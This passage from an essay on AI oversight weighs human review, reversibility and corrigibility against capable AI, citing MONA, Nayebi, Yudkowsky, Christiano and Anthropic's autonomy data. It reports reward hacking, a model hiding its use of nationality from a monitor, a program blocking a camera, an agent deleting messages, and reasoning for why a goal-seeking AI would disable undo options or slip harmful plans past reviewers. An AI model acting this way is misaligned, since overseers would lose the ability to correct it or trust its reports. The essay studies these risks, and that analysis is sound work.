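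He suggested modeling the problem with a threshold rather than the insurer's power law, in which the frequency of events falls in a fixed proportion as their size grows. A product that fails too often is worth little. He said he wouldn't use Google Docs if it had a 0.1% chance of failing to save his work. Once the failure rate drops below a certain level, people start to buy the product, and their money pays for further improvements. In his example, a failure rate of 0.1% might win 1% of the potential market, 0.01% might win half of it, and 0.001% might win 99%.

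In this model, "the value is in the long tail" means that the threshold is very low and that reaching it takes more effort than people expect. Testing and repair can still reach it in some fields. Shah cited the big technology companies, which write software with faults and then fix them. Wentworth agreed that their products make a lot of money despite being full of bugs, but said this is only because the bugs are tolerable. If one bug in a hundred killed somebody, he said, lawsuits would have put those companies out of business years ago. He accepted the threshold model and said that Shah had put the point better than he had.

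Driverless cars have since passed a threshold of this kind. Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles autonomously, according to the company's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). An independent study of about 50 million of the company's miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). That rate implies about 64 crashes over the miles studied. Waymo still has a long tail of failures, but they are now rare enough for it to sell rides without a driver.

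Waymo still uses people to assist its cars. *Advice not control* (2026), a Waymo publication, reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. That is far too few to catch a car that is about to crash, so the car has to handle emergencies itself. Wentworth's objection about reaction time no longer applies when people handle only the slower problems. It is unclear how much work that leaves them. Seven companies, including Waymo, answered a US senator's questions about remote staff, but none disclosed how often those staff step in, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

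Waymo's methods partly support Wentworth's warning about fixing faults as they appear. The company says it is impossible to find every unusual case on the road. It runs tens of billions of simulated miles in which surrounding traffic reacts to the car, so engineers can discover rare events before a real car meets them. A separate onboard system checks every path the driving software proposes and can block one that breaks a limit or risks a collision. Both methods are closer to the stress tests and formal checks that Wentworth thought highly reliable software needed.

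Self-driving cars are good evidence that persistent engineering can produce value in a field with a long tail of rare failures. They are weaker evidence about danger, because even a terrible car crash is limited in scale. Waymo can have dozens of crashes and learn from each of them, while Wentworth's worst cases allow no second attempt.

### Whether a blunder could be catastrophic

Shah still disagreed about those worst cases. He no longer thought that people could eliminate most of the risk of AI systems making dumb mistakes, and he expected some of the mistakes to kill people. This is a big retreat from his 95%, since the two limits were meant to stop honest mistakes. But he thought it was very hard to cause an existential catastrophe by accident, and that an AI would have to be trying to cause one.

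He added that an AI able to cause such a catastrophe would need to generalise very well, because it would have no earlier example to learn from. Such an AI should also cope well with unusual cases, just as people can often do a new task with few mistakes, or can at least tell when the risk of error is too high.

Shah himself noted that this argument has a gap, because an AI might generalise well about how the world works but badly about what people want. Wentworth thought that was roughly the right objection. He imagined a machine with unlimited data and computing power, which could predict everything and still misunderstand its instructions in countless rare cases. With realistic amounts of both, he saw a strong chance that good prediction would bring good understanding, but he knew of no theory for predicting when it would stop doing so. Shah strongly agreed, and called this one of two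 arguments for AI safety work that he found convincing. He took it to mean that nobody could be confident of success, not that failure was to be expected.

By the end, they were much closer than their first comments suggest. Wentworth put the chance that advanced AI would turn out aligned by default at 20% or more. He said they still differed partly because he was playing to win, and wanted AI to create enormous value as well as avoid disaster. Shah replied that his own suggestion of testing and reversibility had been aimed much more at not losing.

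Shah's claim about blunders is plausible for an agent that tidies files or writes code. It is harder to accept for a system that directly controls something already capable of mass destruction, such as the nuclear weapons in Wentworth's example, because a misread instruction might be enough to cause a catastrophe. People can withhold that kind of control without fully solving the translation problem, but this precaution is less reassuring if the AI might try to take that control itself.

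## The case that a capable AI with aims of its own would defeat both limits

The failures considered so far have been accidents, but an AI that pursues a goal might try to get past a safeguard. Shah raised this himself in the comments under *Alignment as Translation*, where he said the standard argument against relying on testing and engineering is that this approach "fails in the presence of optimization". Optimisation here means searching possible actions for those that do best by some measure.

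### How a goal turns the limits into obstacles

Suppose an AI ranks its plans by how much each is likely to achieve. One plan would achieve 100 units of whatever the AI is pursuing, but there is a 90% chance that people will dislike the result and reverse it, so the plan is worth 10 units on average. A version that also stopped people from reversing it would be worth 100. The AI would have reason to choose that version even if preventing the reversal used up 80 units, because the remaining 20 is more than 10. This would be true even if the AI didn't hate anyone or care about its own survival. The AI has a reason to disable the undo option because people would use it to reverse results they dislike, which is why they built it.

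Double-checking has a similar weakness. Imagine 1,000 plans that would all do a job, ten of which are harmful, and a reviewer who would spot nine of those ten. If the AI picks a plan without regard to harm, the chance that it proposes a harmful plan and the reviewer approves it is 0.1%. But if the AI wants what the plan the reviewer would miss would bring about, and can predict the reviewer's reactions, it will propose that plan. Harm is then almost certain, even though the reviewer is as good as before. We therefore can't infer much about an AI of this kind from Shah's figure of 95%, whatever its merits for accidents.

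Wentworth agreed that optimisation would be enough to make Shah's two limits nearly useless against the worst risks, but he didn't think it was necessary, because he expected rare accidents to have the same effect. Shah was less sure how to separate the two cases. He pointed out that an AI able to make large, irreversible changes might plan to start by disabling the undo button, but that describing it this way seemed to reintroduce optimisation.

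### Plans too powerful to check

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about advanced AI, was much more pessimistic. His *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists reasons to expect such AI to kill everyone, and argues that people could not safely check the plans that matter most.

Yudkowsky argued that a company that keeps its AI weak enough to be safe doesn't remove the danger, because within a couple of years several others will be able to build one that could destroy the world. He concluded that someone would have to use a powerful AI to stop them, which he called a pivotal act. His example was destroying the specialised chips that AI runs on. He didn't recommend this, but he thought it showed roughly how much power a pivotal act would take.

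People can't do anything like that now, so the AI would have to know things that they don't. They then couldn't work out from their own knowledge what its plan would do. Yudkowsky compared them to someone in the thirteenth century who sees the full design of an air conditioner and still can't tell why cold air comes out. He thought that if people could foresee everything a plan would do, the AI that wrote it would be too weak for the task.

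He would also reject Shah's suggestion that people can unplug the system and start again, because he expected the first serious failure of a sufficiently powerful AI to kill everyone. He did think people could solve the problem with a century of work and unlimited retries.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that a pivotal act is needed. If many smaller pieces of work could make the world safe, people might be able to check each one, even if nobody could check a plan to do everything at once.

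### Whether checking is easier than producing

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that powerful AI had a good chance of "deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity", and that there might be no clear warning beforehand. But he disliked the idea of a pivotal act and thought Yudkowsky was probably wrong about checking. He wrote that in research and development, "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain".

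Christiano gave several examples when readers asked for them. A mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with one. Judging a program is easier than writing it, if the reviewer can use it, ask the author to explain it and see good tests. Physicists can confirm that a theory fits the evidence much more easily than they can invent it. Running experiments on a quantum computer to see if it works is much easier than building one.

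In these examples, whoever produces the work generally wants it to be good. One reader asked whether checking would still be easier if the producer were trying to deceive the checker. Christiano thought somebody could design computer hardware that looked useful but wasn't, though this would be much harder than designing useful hardware. He added that recognising a sound explanation of its flaw would be easier than designing the deceptive hardware.

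This matters because people wouldn't have to find every flaw themselves. In a later exchange with Wentworth, Christiano said that it's extremely hard to tell whether a program has a security hole, but quite easy to confirm a correct claim that it has one. So people could have one AI look for problems in another's work, and judge only the problems it reported. Yudkowsky expected this to fail once AIs were advanced enough to strike deals with one another, because the checker could gain more by letting the other AI's work through.

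Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, doubted Christiano's claim even for cases without such deals. He expected that if he picked a random object in his house and researched it in depth, he would usually find a flaw that he had missed but would gladly have paid to fix. For instance, he had often had a sore neck at a desk before he worked out that the chair and screen were holding his head at an awkward angle. Buyers who don't know what to look for can't reward a company for getting it right, so such flaws persist. He thought people who handed alignment research to an AI would get flawed work for the same reason.

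Wentworth also gave an example from mathematics in which producing is easy and checking is impossible. Anyone can write a program that is certain to stop, but no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will stop. Christiano replied that a customer who couldn't tell whether a program would stop could send it back and ask for one that obviously would. Wentworth wasn't reassured, because an author who wanted to deceive the customer would look for a program that only appeared certain to stop.

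Some of the disagreement is over whether checking work is easy or only easier than doing it. A commenter under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* objected that a chair with hidden faults doesn't count against Christiano unless making a better chair would be easier than noticing the faults. The commenter is right, but a plan that would take people ten years to devise might still take them a year to check, and an AI might write it in an afternoon.

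Wentworth can also grant that most things are easy to check, because his argument requires only one property of an AI that is both hard to check and necessary for people to survive. Christiano's argument requires more. People must be able to reject whatever they can't follow and still get enough useful work from AI, their helpers must report the flaws that matter, and a flaw that everyone misses must not be fatal. He argued that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching a bad piece of work. That seems reasonable for thousands of small research tasks, where people can learn from one failure before the next, but much less reasonable for a single plan that could kill everyone.

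Formal proofs would not solve the problem of translating a person's values into precise terms, even though a computer can check every step. One commenter imagined an AI that supplied a proof that a particular fridge was the best one for its buyer's long-term values. The logic would be easy to check, but the buyer couldn't tell whether the proof had started from a correct account of those values.

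### Why Google DeepMind would not rely on people alone

Five years after his exchange with Wentworth, Shah was the senior author of *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), which starts from the expectation that AI will eventually outgrow people's ability to detect its failures and anticipate its plans. The paper points to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go. In 2016 it played a move, now known as Move 37, that top players at first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. The rules of Go decide who has won. When nobody can define success so exactly, people may be unable to tell whether a baffling action is part of a brilliant plan or a harmful one.

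The Google DeepMind team also had doubts about limiting what an AI may do. Their example was preventing an agent from fully deleting a file, much like the architecture firm's holding folder. They called such limits sensible, but thought the limits worked best where people know which actions are dangerous and there are few ways to reach any given result. Elsewhere, an agent usually has many ways to reach the same result, and people have to think of all of them.

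Repairing faults as they appear also assumes that people will notice something has gone wrong, find a repair that doesn't break the system, be able to switch it off and replace it, and do all this before the damage is serious. Farquhar and colleagues thought these assumptions were reasonable for the systems of 2025, but an AI with its own aims might cause any of them to fail.

### Training an AI not to plan beyond what people understand

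MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) is a training method meant to keep an AI from making plans its overseers can't understand. It changes reinforcement learning, in which an AI tries actions and training makes the ones that earn reward more likely.

An ordinary system learns to maximise its total reward over time, *r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …*, where *r₀* is the reward for the current action, *r₁* is the reward for the next one, and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of later rewards. The system can therefore learn to do something now because doing so will bring more reward many steps later, even if no person understands why. Sometimes that later reward comes from reward hacking.

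MONA drops every term after the first and adds an approval score, so the system maximises *r₀ + a*. An overseer sets *a* by judging how useful the action is likely to be later, before seeing its results. If the architecture firm trained its agent this way, an employee would score each proposed change by whether she expected it to help tidy the drive. The agent would gain nothing from a sequence of changes whose purpose she couldn't see.

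Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three settings, in each case giving MONA and ordinary training the same feedback.

- **Writing code.** A Google language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, but no one checked whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but very easy to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA it earned less measured reward and wrote better code.
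- **Reviewing loans.** A language model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, and then decided whether to approve it from the rewritten version. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow did so 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have done without using nationality, although a monitor found almost no mention of it. When the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, the model's performance fell sharply. With MONA, it got roughly the best score possible without nationality, and the change made no difference.
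- **Pushing blocks.** A simple program earned a point for pushing a block into a hole, after which a camera was supposed to end the task. A program that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera and score twice. With MONA it pushed in one block, as intended.

In one run of the loan experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality instead of penalising it, and it still used nationality without mentioning it. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. So the experiment shows that ordinary training can produce behaviour that a monitor misses, but not that the model was trying to escape the monitor.

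MONA also stopped working when the approval scores depended on results. In a variation of the loan test, the researchers based each score on the decision that another copy of the model reached from the rewritten application, and the hidden use of nationality came back. Shah's 2020 plan relied on results to show what an AI had understood, but MONA keeps results out of training because an AI that learns from them can also learn to produce results that only look good.

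The drawback is that the AI will not learn good strategies that its overseers can't appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues thought that MONA would find it difficult, if not impossible, to produce a Move 37. They proved that it would lose nothing with perfect approval scores, but these would require an overseer who already knew the value of every move. In the block-pushing test, less accurate scores made the short-sighted program less reliable. Letting it plan a few steps ahead restored its performance without the cheating, but planning much further brought the cheating back. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025 because of this drawback.

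The method also does nothing about a single action that looks better than it is, so each step has to be small enough for a person to judge and too small to do unacceptable damage. It only removes a reason to learn hidden plans, so a model that had picked up aims of its own elsewhere in its training might still pursue them. The two tests with language models involved only two steps each, far fewer than a modern agent takes in a day's work.

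### Making deference the AI's first goal

MONA leaves the limits outside the AI and is meant to make its plans easier to check. Another approach is to give the AI aims that favor the limits. A corrigible AI is one that lets people correct it or shut it down. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves that no single reward can guarantee this in every setting where the AI could shut down, tamper with its own reward, or cause a disaster that its reward counts as good. In such a setting, an AI that expects more reward from continuing than from shutting down will continue.

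Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, therefore gives the AI five separate goals, in strict order:

1. Wait for a person's approval before acting.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid actions that close off future options.
5. Do the task.

The fourth goal is a one-step test of reversibility. The AI estimates how its action would change several measures of what remains possible, such as whether a contract can still be recovered, and receives a penalty equal to the average change. With four measures, permanently deleting the contract might lower one from 1 to 0 and leave the others unchanged, for a penalty of 0.25. Moving it to a holding folder would incur no penalty.

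Weights keep the goals in order of priority. Suppose they are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1, and that the score for the task runs from −1 to 1. Waiting scores +10 and acting without approval scores −10, a difference of 20. The full range of the last three goals adds up to only 19, so whatever the task, the AI can't make up that difference by lying, making an irreversible change and doing the task perfectly.

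Nayebi proved that in a single-round game, an AI with these goals always waits, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and takes the most reversible course, and pursues the task only within those bounds. This holds even if the person makes poor decisions. But it doesn't guarantee that the person benefits, since an obedient AI can carry out a bad order. To prove a benefit, Nayebi had to assume that shutting down is harmless on average and that the person always stops the AI when the available information suggests that continuing would be worse. Wentworth's doubts about reviewers are mostly about the second assumption.

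Real systems would have to learn the five goals and would learn them imperfectly. In the single-round game, the chance of failure rises at most in proportion to the error. Nayebi extended the result to games with many rounds, in which the AI can also create other AIs that inherit its goals, but only under very restrictive conditions. By the paper's definitions, these conditions can all hold only if the AI values a reward one step ahead at less than an eleventh of an immediate one. If the AI values the later reward at a twelfth, the upper limit on the chance of failure over ten rounds is more than five billion times the limit for one round. The true chance may be far lower, but the proof gives little assurance about a long job.

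Nayebi has answered a related concern by pointing out that the first four goals are one-step tests, so only the task requires planning. That would make the scheme less fragile than the many-round proof suggests. It also makes the scheme similar to MONA, since both are meant to keep the AI safe by giving it no reason to plan far ahead about oversight.

The harder question is whether training can produce an AI that has these goals. Nayebi regards the remaining problem as an ordinary machine-learning one of measuring obedience, honesty and reversibility accurately. He admits that current measures of honesty and reversibility work for short chats but not yet for agents that run for hours. Yudkowsky would say that producing such an AI is the whole difficulty. He argued that training a system on an exact objective doesn't make it pursue that objective in new situations, and that letting people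 shut it down conflicts with almost any other goal it might have. Nayebi's proof assumes an AI that already has the right goals, so it can't settle whether training can produce one.

An inspector also could not always tell afterwards whether an AI will ever break the rules. Nayebi proved that no general procedure can decide this for an arbitrary AI, such as one that an attacker has altered. People can efficiently check whether an AI will break the rules within a fixed number of steps, which is another reason to prefer short tasks with frequent reviews.

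### Harms the limits would still address

Even if a capable AI with its own aims would defeat both limits, the limits would still help with honest mistakes. The agent that misread a folder of family photos was not trying to prevent anyone from restoring them.

An agent that overreaches, for example by using a password it happened to find, is usually trying to finish the job, and a rule that holds its actions for approval will often stop it. But an agent that removes obstacles to finishing its task may come to treat the approval step as another obstacle. The limits work against overreach only if the agent can't change the software that enforces them.

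If the AI has aims of its own, the limits protect people only until it can predict what reviewers will miss or reach the means of undoing its work. They may still be valuable before then, because people could catch a clumsy attempt and learn from it. After that, a long record of approved actions could make people more confident even though they have less reason to be.

When Anthropic described its screening system, it had seen no sign in everyday use of a capable AI with aims of its own. The agent that kept deleting a researcher's messages broke a limit, but an agent can do that without a hidden purpose. This is less reassuring about very capable systems than about clumsy ones, because the capable ones would have reason to behave well while people were watching.

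Farquhar and colleagues advised developers to respond to reward hacking in current systems with more monitoring, since people could probably still detect and fix it before it did catastrophic harm. As AI becomes more capable, and especially once models seem able to copy themselves, they advised developers to presume instead that some important failures will go undetected or be hard to fix.

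## The case that competition would wear the limits away

Even if an AI never resists the two limits, the people who run it may remove them to save time and money. AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton gave this warning with several colleagues in a 2024 paper that Lee quotes in Understanding AI. They expected autonomous AI to become faster and cheaper than human workers. Companies, governments and militaries might then have to "cut back on expensive human verification of AI decisions" or lose to rivals that did.

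### Why firms might drop a check they all want

Two hypothetical architecture firms bid for the same contracts and use agents to produce drawings. If both pay people to review the drawings, each earns a profit of 10. If only one skips review, it can bid lower and deliver sooner, so it earns 12 and its rival earns 5. If both skip review, neither has an advantage, and the uncaught errors cost them more than review would have, so each earns 8.

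| A firm's profit | Rival reviews | Rival skips review |
|---|---|---|
| Firm reviews | 10 | 5 |
| Firm skips review | 12 | 8 |

Each firm does better by skipping review, whatever the other does, so both skip it and earn 8. Each would have earned 10 if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen even when neither firm is reckless.

The temptation to skip review grows as AI gets faster. If a person takes five hours to produce a drawing and a colleague takes an hour to review it, skipping the review makes the firm 1.2 times as fast. If an agent produces the drawing in six minutes, skipping the review makes the firm 11 times as fast. Something like this is happening in software. In *AI agents are great at writing new code*, Hale (2026) described review as the next bottleneck.

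John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought the pressure to loosen limits on AI would persist even if alignment went well. In a 2023 talk, *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, he imagined AIs that basically did what people intended and outperformed them at almost every job. He expected strong economic incentives to let these AIs run companies, because they would make decisions faster and be easier to manage than human staff. He thought the same might apply to militaries and governments.

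Schulman's tentative remedy was a "leash". The AI would have to ask a person before it did anything consequential, such as firing someone or making a large payment. The person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks, not just click "OK", so the AI might need to teach them the background and even quiz them. He thought developers could start on this straight away, since an assistant that asks before it spends money also helps protect its user from phishing.

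He called the idea deeply flawed and predicted "a lot of pressure to get rid of this" because it would slow things down. Schulman's quiz would take much longer than a click, so a firm would gain more by dropping the quiz than by dropping a click. Firms under competition may therefore drop the most careful checks first.

### Industries that already put up with delay

Lee thinks the dilemma that Bengio and Hinton described shows "a failure of imagination". He points out that many organisations could already be far more productive if they cut back on oversight, but they choose not to. Engineers at big banks and health care companies complain about bureaucracy, but the people who approve decisions there can be sued or fired over a bad one, and they aren't fired for holding too many meetings. Lee argues that in industries like finance, medicine and aviation, the gain from speed is small compared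 with the harm from a serious mistake. A rival also gains little by skipping review where the work itself is slow, as with his factory.

Lee's reply amounts to changing the numbers in the table. Suppose lawsuits and fines cost a firm that skips review an extra 4 on average. It would earn 8 instead of 12 against a careful rival, and 4 instead of 8 against a careless one, so review would be the better choice in both cases.

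This suggests that competition threatens checks most when the harm falls mainly on people outside the firm, or when speed decides who wins. For example, a company whose agent reads a stranger's private messages may never hear about it, whereas a bank that loses its customers' money usually has to pay for it.

Lee accepts that AI agents might nudge some organisations towards more risk. Review could decline a great deal without disappearing. For example, a hospital could still have a doctor review every treatment plan an AI proposed, but give her a tenth of the time for each.

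### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) provides some of the best data on whether people loosen their checks. It draws on two sources. The first is Anthropic's public API, which other businesses use to build on its models. The API data cover many kinds of agent at thousands of customers, but the researchers could examine only one tool call (a single action an agent takes through a tool) at a time. The second is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The researchers could follow whole Claude Code sessions, but it is only one product, and people use it overwhelmingly for software.

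Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

Some agents also worked alone for longer. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 in January 2026, then fell somewhat. The median stayed at around 45 seconds. Anthropic's staff intervened 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

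Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from its API. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and a person appeared to be involved in some way in 73%. Only 0.8% seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 actions in the sample.

The 73% is probably too high. Claude did the classifying, and people at Anthropic who checked its work found that it sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. But some customers may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. The sample also mixes tests with real work and gives extra weight to jobs with many tool calls. It covers one company's models up to early 2026, and nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where results are unusually easy to test.

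### Eroding oversight or earned trust

The rise in automatic approval could be a sign of the decline that Bengio and Hinton feared. It could also be the start of the growing trust that Shah described, in which people check an AI less once it has proved reliable.

Anthropic leans towards trust as the explanation. It argues that experienced users have moved from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. The increase in interruptions supports this, because people who had stopped paying attention would presumably interrupt less.

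There are other explanations, though. Someone who approves every command can stop a bad one by refusing it, so they have less need to interrupt. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which require more correction. The interruption rate also doesn't show how many mistakes people missed, so interrupting 9% of turns could be good supervision if 10% needed it or poor supervision if 30% did.

The comparison between new and experienced users is also imperfect, because anyone who reaches 750 sessions liked the agent enough to keep using it and may have been more trusting from the start. And since Claude Code asks for approval by default, some of the change may just reflect people adjusting their settings.

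The figures for Anthropic's staff are better evidence that the trust was earned, because the agent succeeded more often as people intervened less. But Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and an agent can finish a task and still do damage.

Shah's path fits less well with how supervision varied between tasks. He suggested that people would stop checking simple tasks before harder ones, but Anthropic found that a person was involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. One of Anthropic's explanations is that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. If so, people were dropping some checks because of the effort, whether or not the agent had earned their trust.

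Claude Code partly made up for this by stopping to ask for clarification, which it did more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic warns, however, that it may not stop at the right moments.

None of this shows that competition was responsible. A programmer with no rivals might still turn off approval requests because of approval fatigue, the decline in attention as requests pile up. A proper test would compare how quickly checks decline in highly competitive markets and in sheltered ones. Anthropic did not attempt this comparison.

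Anthropic has since let its users hand most of their approvals to an automatic classifier. *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced a mode in which the classifier reviews each tool call before it runs, so a developer can start a large task and walk away. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in August 2026 that this was a better solution than constantly asking people to approve actions. He also pointed out that auto mode still would not have prevented the action in 11% of cases. The classifier may well be safer than a bored human, but it is a different safeguard from Shah's, which relied on people having time to look.

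### Reviewers who lose the ability to check

A company might keep all its reviewers and still lose much of the benefit of review. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising AI wears away the skills it requires. Their August paper brings together earlier research and contains no new experiment.

The idea goes back to "Ironies of Automation," a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. As a machine takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice and knows less about what is happening, but still has to step in when something unusual happens. An architect who has spent three years only approving an agent's drawings may be worse at spotting a badly placed beam than one who still draws.

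Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced developers who supervised coding agents. These developers tended to treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and to assume that code was correct if it passed its tests. They were also more likely to rely too much on the agent when they worked in an unfamiliar programming language. A less direct study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but it didn't measure how well they could catch an agent's mistakes.

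This research makes the decline plausible but does not show how large it is. A stronger test would follow the same reviewers for a year and measure whether they caught fewer errors over time. Mitchell and colleagues call for more research on these effects in different workplaces.

They also describe how the problem could reinforce itself. Developers often use people's approval to train or evaluate their AI systems. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident, simple summaries. The next reviewers would then find it even harder to notice what was wrong.

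Competition between companies that sell agents could also weaken the limits. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people may dislike systems designed to stop them from relying on AI too much. A company that makes its users pause and think could therefore lose them to one that doesn't, even if the pauses would have prevented serious mistakes.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only gives people something to read, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as AI is changing. They suggest that companies have an agent's work approved by people who don't benefit from its approval, and stop rewarding reviewers for volume. Both measures cost money, so a firm that adopts them when its competitors don't is still at a disadvantage.

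### The race to build better AI

Lee's reply seems weakest for AI research. Much of the work happens on computers, so there is often no slow construction stage to absorb the delay that review causes. A company that gets ahead may also be able to use its better AI to extend its lead.

In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research, and concluded that people remained involved even though AI was automating parts of the work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

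The following month, the independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff had spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. They would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times, and got 1.4 when they included other developers' models. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up.

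Both accounts could be right. They cover different companies, and Google's figure counts the changes that involved a person, while METR's main estimate measures how quickly the models improved. Involvement could mean writing half of a change, or glancing at it and giving a new instruction. If an engineer handles ten times as many changes and spends a tenth of the time on each, the 88% stays the same even though each change gets much less checking.

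Google's account also became harder to interpret in late November. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term to mean AI helping scientists design, train and debug its successors. His remark is in some tension with the October finding, but it was less precise than the report, and he may have been referring to newer work.

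Google and Anthropic both show clear signs of competitive pressure. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reports that Google co-founder Sergey Brin joined a team set up to improve Gemini's coding. He told staff that better coding was a step towards self-improving AI, and urged DeepMind to have its models do most of the development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, giving as its reason that the information could speed up other AI developers. Competition can therefore make it harder for the public to check a company, whatever happens to the company's internal checks.

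Neither case shows that a company dropped a safety check to keep up. But a delay sets a company back further as research speeds up. At twice the old pace, a company that pauses for a month to review its work gives up what used to be two months of progress. The pressure to keep up may increase further, since METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

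### Rules that bind every rival

The two architecture firms would both be better off if something forced them to keep review. In the table, a firm gains 2 by skipping review when its rival is careful and 3 when its rival is careless. If the penalty averages more than 3 across all offenders, caught or not, a firm does better to keep review whatever its rival does. If inspectors catch a quarter of offenders, the fine has to be more than 12.

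A rule like this leaves the alignment tax in place but removes the competitive disadvantage, so a company might sincerely support a law that requires checks it would not keep up on its own.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is partly a rule of this kind. It requires human oversight of systems the Act treats as high-risk, including some used in hiring and lending. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, people must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, and override or reverse it, and they must stay alert to the danger of trusting it too much. The architecture firm's file-tidying agent would probably fall outside these rules.

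Companies don't have to meet these requirements yet. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, Article 14 does little to stop a less careful company from undercutting a more careful one.

Deciding what a rule should require is also difficult. Anthropic argues against making people approve every action, because this would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells agents, so it has an interest in looser rules, but Mitchell and colleagues also think that constant approval requests lead to poor supervision. Anthropic would prefer rules that require people to be in a position to monitor an agent and intervene. This is a better goal but harder to enforce, because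 it is easier for an inspector to count the approvals in a log than to tell whether people understood what they were approving.

Schulman worried more about rules that went too far. He thought the most serious flaw in his leash was that regulators would face pressure to stop AI from doing jobs it should be allowed to do. His example was New York's subway, which he said still had conductors because their union had lobbied for them. A rule that requires a person to be present might protect that person's job without catching many mistakes.

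Companies can also write rules for themselves. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), a model would have to accept being shut down and would have to fail at a task rather than get around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training but planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

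The code would help with overreach if training made the models follow it. But Microsoft would lose out whenever its models gave up on a task, and its rivals would not have to accept the same losses. Some customers may prefer a model that stops, especially after an accident like the loss of the stock-options files. If too few do, Microsoft will have a reason to weaken the code.

A company that sets its own rules usually also decides when they apply. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that is met when AI has made progress about twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much to the research. In early November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought Anthropic had probably already crossed it, judging from the report by her colleagues at METR. Anthropic announced on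 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

### Competitors outside the rule

Suppose a third architecture firm enters the market from a country with no such rule. It skips review, bids lower than the other two and takes their contracts. The rule still stops those two from undercutting each other in the same way, but they now have a good reason to lobby against it.

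Lawmakers can close part of this gap by applying the rule to everyone who sells in their market. The AI Act, for example, covers systems sold in the EU wherever the seller is based. But it would do little about a company elsewhere that used unchecked agents to speed up its own research, and it doesn't cover military systems. Speed may matter a great deal in both cases.

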